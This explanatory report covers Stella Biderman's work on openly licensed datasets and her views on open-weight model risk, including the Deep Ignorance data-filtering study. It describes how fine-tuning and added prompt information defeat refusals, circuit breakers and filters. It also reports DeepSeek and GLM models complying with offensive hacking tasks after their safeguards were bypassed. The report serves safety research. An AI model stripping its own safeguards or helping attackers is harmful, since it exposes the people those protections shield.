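Biderman's practical answer is to build datasets from text that anyone may use. The meeting of dataset builders that Mozilla and EleutherAI organized led to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, which sets out seven principles for doing so. These include supporting competition among developers, making datasets reproducible, respecting the wishes of people who don't want their work used, and preserving data for the long term. The paper also describes the obstacles: ownership records are often missing or wrong, and digitizing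 printed material is expensive.

Even an explicit license can mislead. The Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* gives examples such as "CC-BY-SA, all rights reserved", which grants permission to reuse the work and then withholds it. People also re-upload copyrighted work under licenses they had no right to grant. A 2022 audit of three large repositories found missing or incorrect license information for the vast majority of the material.

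The Common Pile is EleutherAI's attempt to do this at scale. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, the dataset took two years to build, with partners including Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and several universities. It holds 8 terabytes of text, about nine times as much as the Pile. The Decoder reports that the text comes from 30 sources, including medical papers, US patents, court rulings, debates in the British Parliament and books from Project Gutenberg.

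To test whether such text is good enough, Biderman and her coauthors trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute.

This is good evidence that developers could have built the small models of 2023 without taking anyone's work. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, which train on many times more text than the Comma models did. It also doesn't settle every complaint from rights holders, because some mislabelled work is probably in the training data, and many open licenses require credit to the author, which a language model doesn't normally give.

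## Does Biderman think open-weight models are dangerous?

Biderman thinks frontier AI is dangerous whether or not developers publish the weights. She has named only one case where keeping a model closed is clearly safer, the generation of child sexual abuse material. She was less worried in 2023, when she saw danger mainly as something to prepare for.

### The view in 2023

Near the end of her 2023 interview on The Changelog, a host asked Biderman whether she felt fear or hope about where AI was taking humanity. "I really don't know," she said. People had feared what GPT-3 might do, but little harm had followed, which Biderman put down to luck. She expected somebody would probably build something dangerous one day. She thought nobody could predict the next big change in AI, so she wanted researchers to build tools that would help them respond to it.

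If GPT-3 was harmless by luck, its record is weak evidence about whether the next model will be harmless. It is also weak evidence about the risks of open release, because OpenAI let people use GPT-3 only through its own service, where the company could cut off anyone who misused the model.

Biderman wanted developers to be able to choose a model's properties during training. Two years later, she and her colleagues tried to control a model's dangerous knowledge this way.

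### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what users type, and ban people who abuse it. If the developer publishes the weights, only the refusals remain, and anyone can remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new text). Safeguards that researchers had designed to withstand fine-tuning failed within a few hundred training steps.

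Biderman's idea was to filter the training data instead. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be little help to an attacker, even if it never refused anything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea, with Biderman as an adviser and co-author.

They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology, and measured what a model knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about things a person would need to understand before working on a biological weapon. The filter had two stages:

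- A program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of papers on these subjects. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
- A small classifier, which the team had trained partly on papers labelled by experts, checked the remaining documents and discarded those on the unwanted subjects.

The second stage needed less than 1% of the computing that training did. EleutherAI's own article on the study, *Deep Ignorance*, calls one version the most effective. In that version, the team used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training. For the first 500 billion, it removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total, including a good deal of harmless text.

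The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions, so differences between them should come from the filtering.

The team also had to fix the test, because picking the longest answer every time scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them.

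The filtered models scored close to chance on this second version, and the best of them did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to undo the protection. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up.

| Attack | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
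|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about the unwanted subject | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Failed quickly |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No effect | Failed quickly |
| Putting the missing information in the prompt | Mostly failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the information | Failed | Failed |

The main result is that filtering resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Combining both methods protected against more attacks than either did alone, but still failed the last test. The team also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, but this did no better than filtering alone.

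### What the study leaves open

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't many. Their attack took less than a day on two chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They think finding good text to train on would be harder, since the WMDP datasets cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore offers the most protection against people with little money or expertise, and much less against a government.

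The models were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. A more capable model might infer the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in. The study couldn't test this possibility, which is probably the biggest reason to doubt that the result will hold for frontier models.

Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

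Anthropic reported a similar result to *Deep Ignorance* that month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, which cut its accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to chance. The model kept its useful abilities, but the reduction in harmful knowledge was far from complete.

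Biderman discussed the study with Goldman (2025) for the *Fortune* article *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, published on 14 August. She said that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive, and that the companies that can afford it say little about pretraining. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. OpenAI had just disclosed that it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for its open-weight model, but it had not disclosed how much it removed or how well the filtering worked.

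Biderman had another motive for the study. She told Goldman she had long been annoyed that OpenAI liked to describe its data as "unfathomably large", as if nobody could know what was in it. The study is good evidence against that idea, because a nonprofit filtered its whole collection in about a day and a half on 80 chips. Frontier companies have far more text to search, but they also have far more chips.

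### The 2026 remarks

By August 2026 Biderman sounded more worried. On The Information Bottleneck, she said she had long expected faster progress in AI than most people did, and that its recent speed had surprised even her. According to *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), which gives her remarks without their context, she also made these claims:

- If the aim is to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should develop frontier models.
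- The way to a safer world is "to make AIs less agentic". An agentic model can carry out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, while a less agentic one mostly answers questions and leaves the action to people.
- In cybersecurity, there is no reason to believe that wide access to AI will help attackers more than defenders in the long run.

Biderman can think it would be safest for nobody to build frontier models and still defend open release. Her remark about frontier models applies only if safety is the sole aim, and she has others. In the same interview she called democracy important, and she has argued since 2020 that a few companies shouldn't be the only ones able to study these systems. She can also think that, since companies are building frontier models anyway, secrecy makes matters worse. A closed model can still go wrong or serve its owner's interests at other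 people's expense, and outsiders have less chance of noticing.

EleutherAI's own releases are also consistent with her view. Its models are far less capable than frontier models, so they add little to what an attacker can already download.

The argument is weaker for an open-weight model that is close to the frontier. Publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka estimates is about three months behind the best closed models, gives everyone much of the ability that Biderman would rather nobody had built. The wish for less agentic AI raises a similar problem. A developer can sell a closed model without tools or limit how long it works unattended, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to tools and leave it running. Biderman may have answered this in the interview, but the surviving sentences don't include an answer.

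Biderman made the exception for child sexual abuse material in a June 2026 post. This case differs from cybersecurity because producing the material is itself the harm, and no defender needs the same ability to protect people. The company behind a closed model can also block requests and report the people who make them. Open models may still be dangerous outside this one clear case. *Deep Ignorance*, which Biderman co-wrote, says that open-weight models create unique risks because people can modify them and use them unmonitored.

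In July 2026 Biderman also replied to Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, about open weights. No copy of her reply has been found, so her argument is unknown.

### No recall, and few working safeguards

The simplest objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that finds people misusing its closed model can change the safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from AISI, the UK institute that worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says that publication permanently removes these options and creates an irreversible risk when the model has dangerous abilities. Biderman doesn't seem to dispute this. *Deep Ignorance* opens with a quotation making the same point, and the study makes sense as a response to it, since a developer who can't fix a model after release has to build the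 protection into the weights beforehand.

Few developers have built such protection. AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models and found that their safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

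AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models. People can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some by AISI's own researchers, needs direct access to the weights. Biderman supports open models for similar reasons, so she and AISI disagree more about how much risk openness is worth than about its benefits.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

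Open-weight models are some months behind closed models at hacking. If they were years behind, defenders could use the better closed models to find and fix most of what an attacker's model could exploit.

AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer exercises in simulated computer networks. In one exercise, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the long exercise, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025, so the closed models' lead had shrunk. However, nobody was defending the simulated networks, and a real company may be harder to attack.

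In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at these tasks and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap has started to grow again, because AISI and Epoch used different tests. Epoch also took its measurement before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released.

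In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of six to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would arrive in October or November 2026, although AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Some people, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, think it is already too late to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. Uren wrote in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organizations to prepare. If Uren is right, a company does little for safety by withholding another model of the same level. But that is only because others have already published theirs, so it doesn't justify publishing a much stronger one.

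### Attackers and defenders

Biderman's remark about cybersecurity was about the long run, and there is a decent argument for it. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. One reader who replied to Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, on the forum LessWrong added that language models are better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at building working attacks from them. But the same reader pointed out that most attacks hit systems that nobody is seriously trying to protect. Better tools won't protect those systems if the organizations running them don't use the tools.

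Defenders can be slow even when they are trying. Firefox is open source, so outsiders can see a security fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The developers had already repaired these flaws, but their users were still exposed. Faster updates would shrink this problem, so the finding doesn't refute a claim about the long run, but it does suggest that the years before then could be bad.

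Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, the hosts of the Interconnects podcast, asked that month whether they had been wrong about open models and hacking. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, had prompted the question. In the notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) links to his earlier view that an open-weight Mythos would have been fine. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described Black October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. But he also read reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were fixing the internet, and he expected the surge in known flaws to level off eventually.

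Black October is hard to count as evidence for or against Biderman's view. Defenders disclose flaws to fix them, so a rise in disclosures can mean defence is improving. Black October also doesn't show how much of the trouble came from open models.

Biderman has responded to worries about defenders by saying that giving them access to AI has, on average, made the world more secure. Even if that is right, it isn't enough to justify publishing weights, because a company can give defenders access to a closed model and keep everyone else out. Publishing is easier to justify for defenders the company would overlook, such as volunteers who maintain old software. Moonshot makes this argument for its Kimi models, saying that open weights help more organizations secure neglected systems.

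### Data filtering at the frontier

Moonshot has also tried Biderman's preferred safeguard on a much larger model. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that the company had removed material on hacking from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than the previous Kimi.

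That is a much smaller effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering brought scores close to chance. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no commercial developer will remove from its training data, while knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology. If so, filtering is least useful in the area where open-weight models now cause the most concern.

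O'Brien (2026) has since become more pessimistic. He wrote in the autumn that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, because attackers can still fine-tune a model or give it the missing information, and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he thought that a model that has to look up dangerous information adds little, since its user could look it up too. He changed his mind because AI agents now speed up his own work enormously, even though he knows how to code. He wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from reasoning about dangerous subjects at all, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

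O'Brien's change of mind is consistent with Biderman's remark about agency, since a model that can act for days on what it reads is dangerous even if it started without the relevant knowledge. He still sees many benefits in open-weight models, including for safety research. Biderman is not known to have responded to his reassessment or to Moonshot's results.
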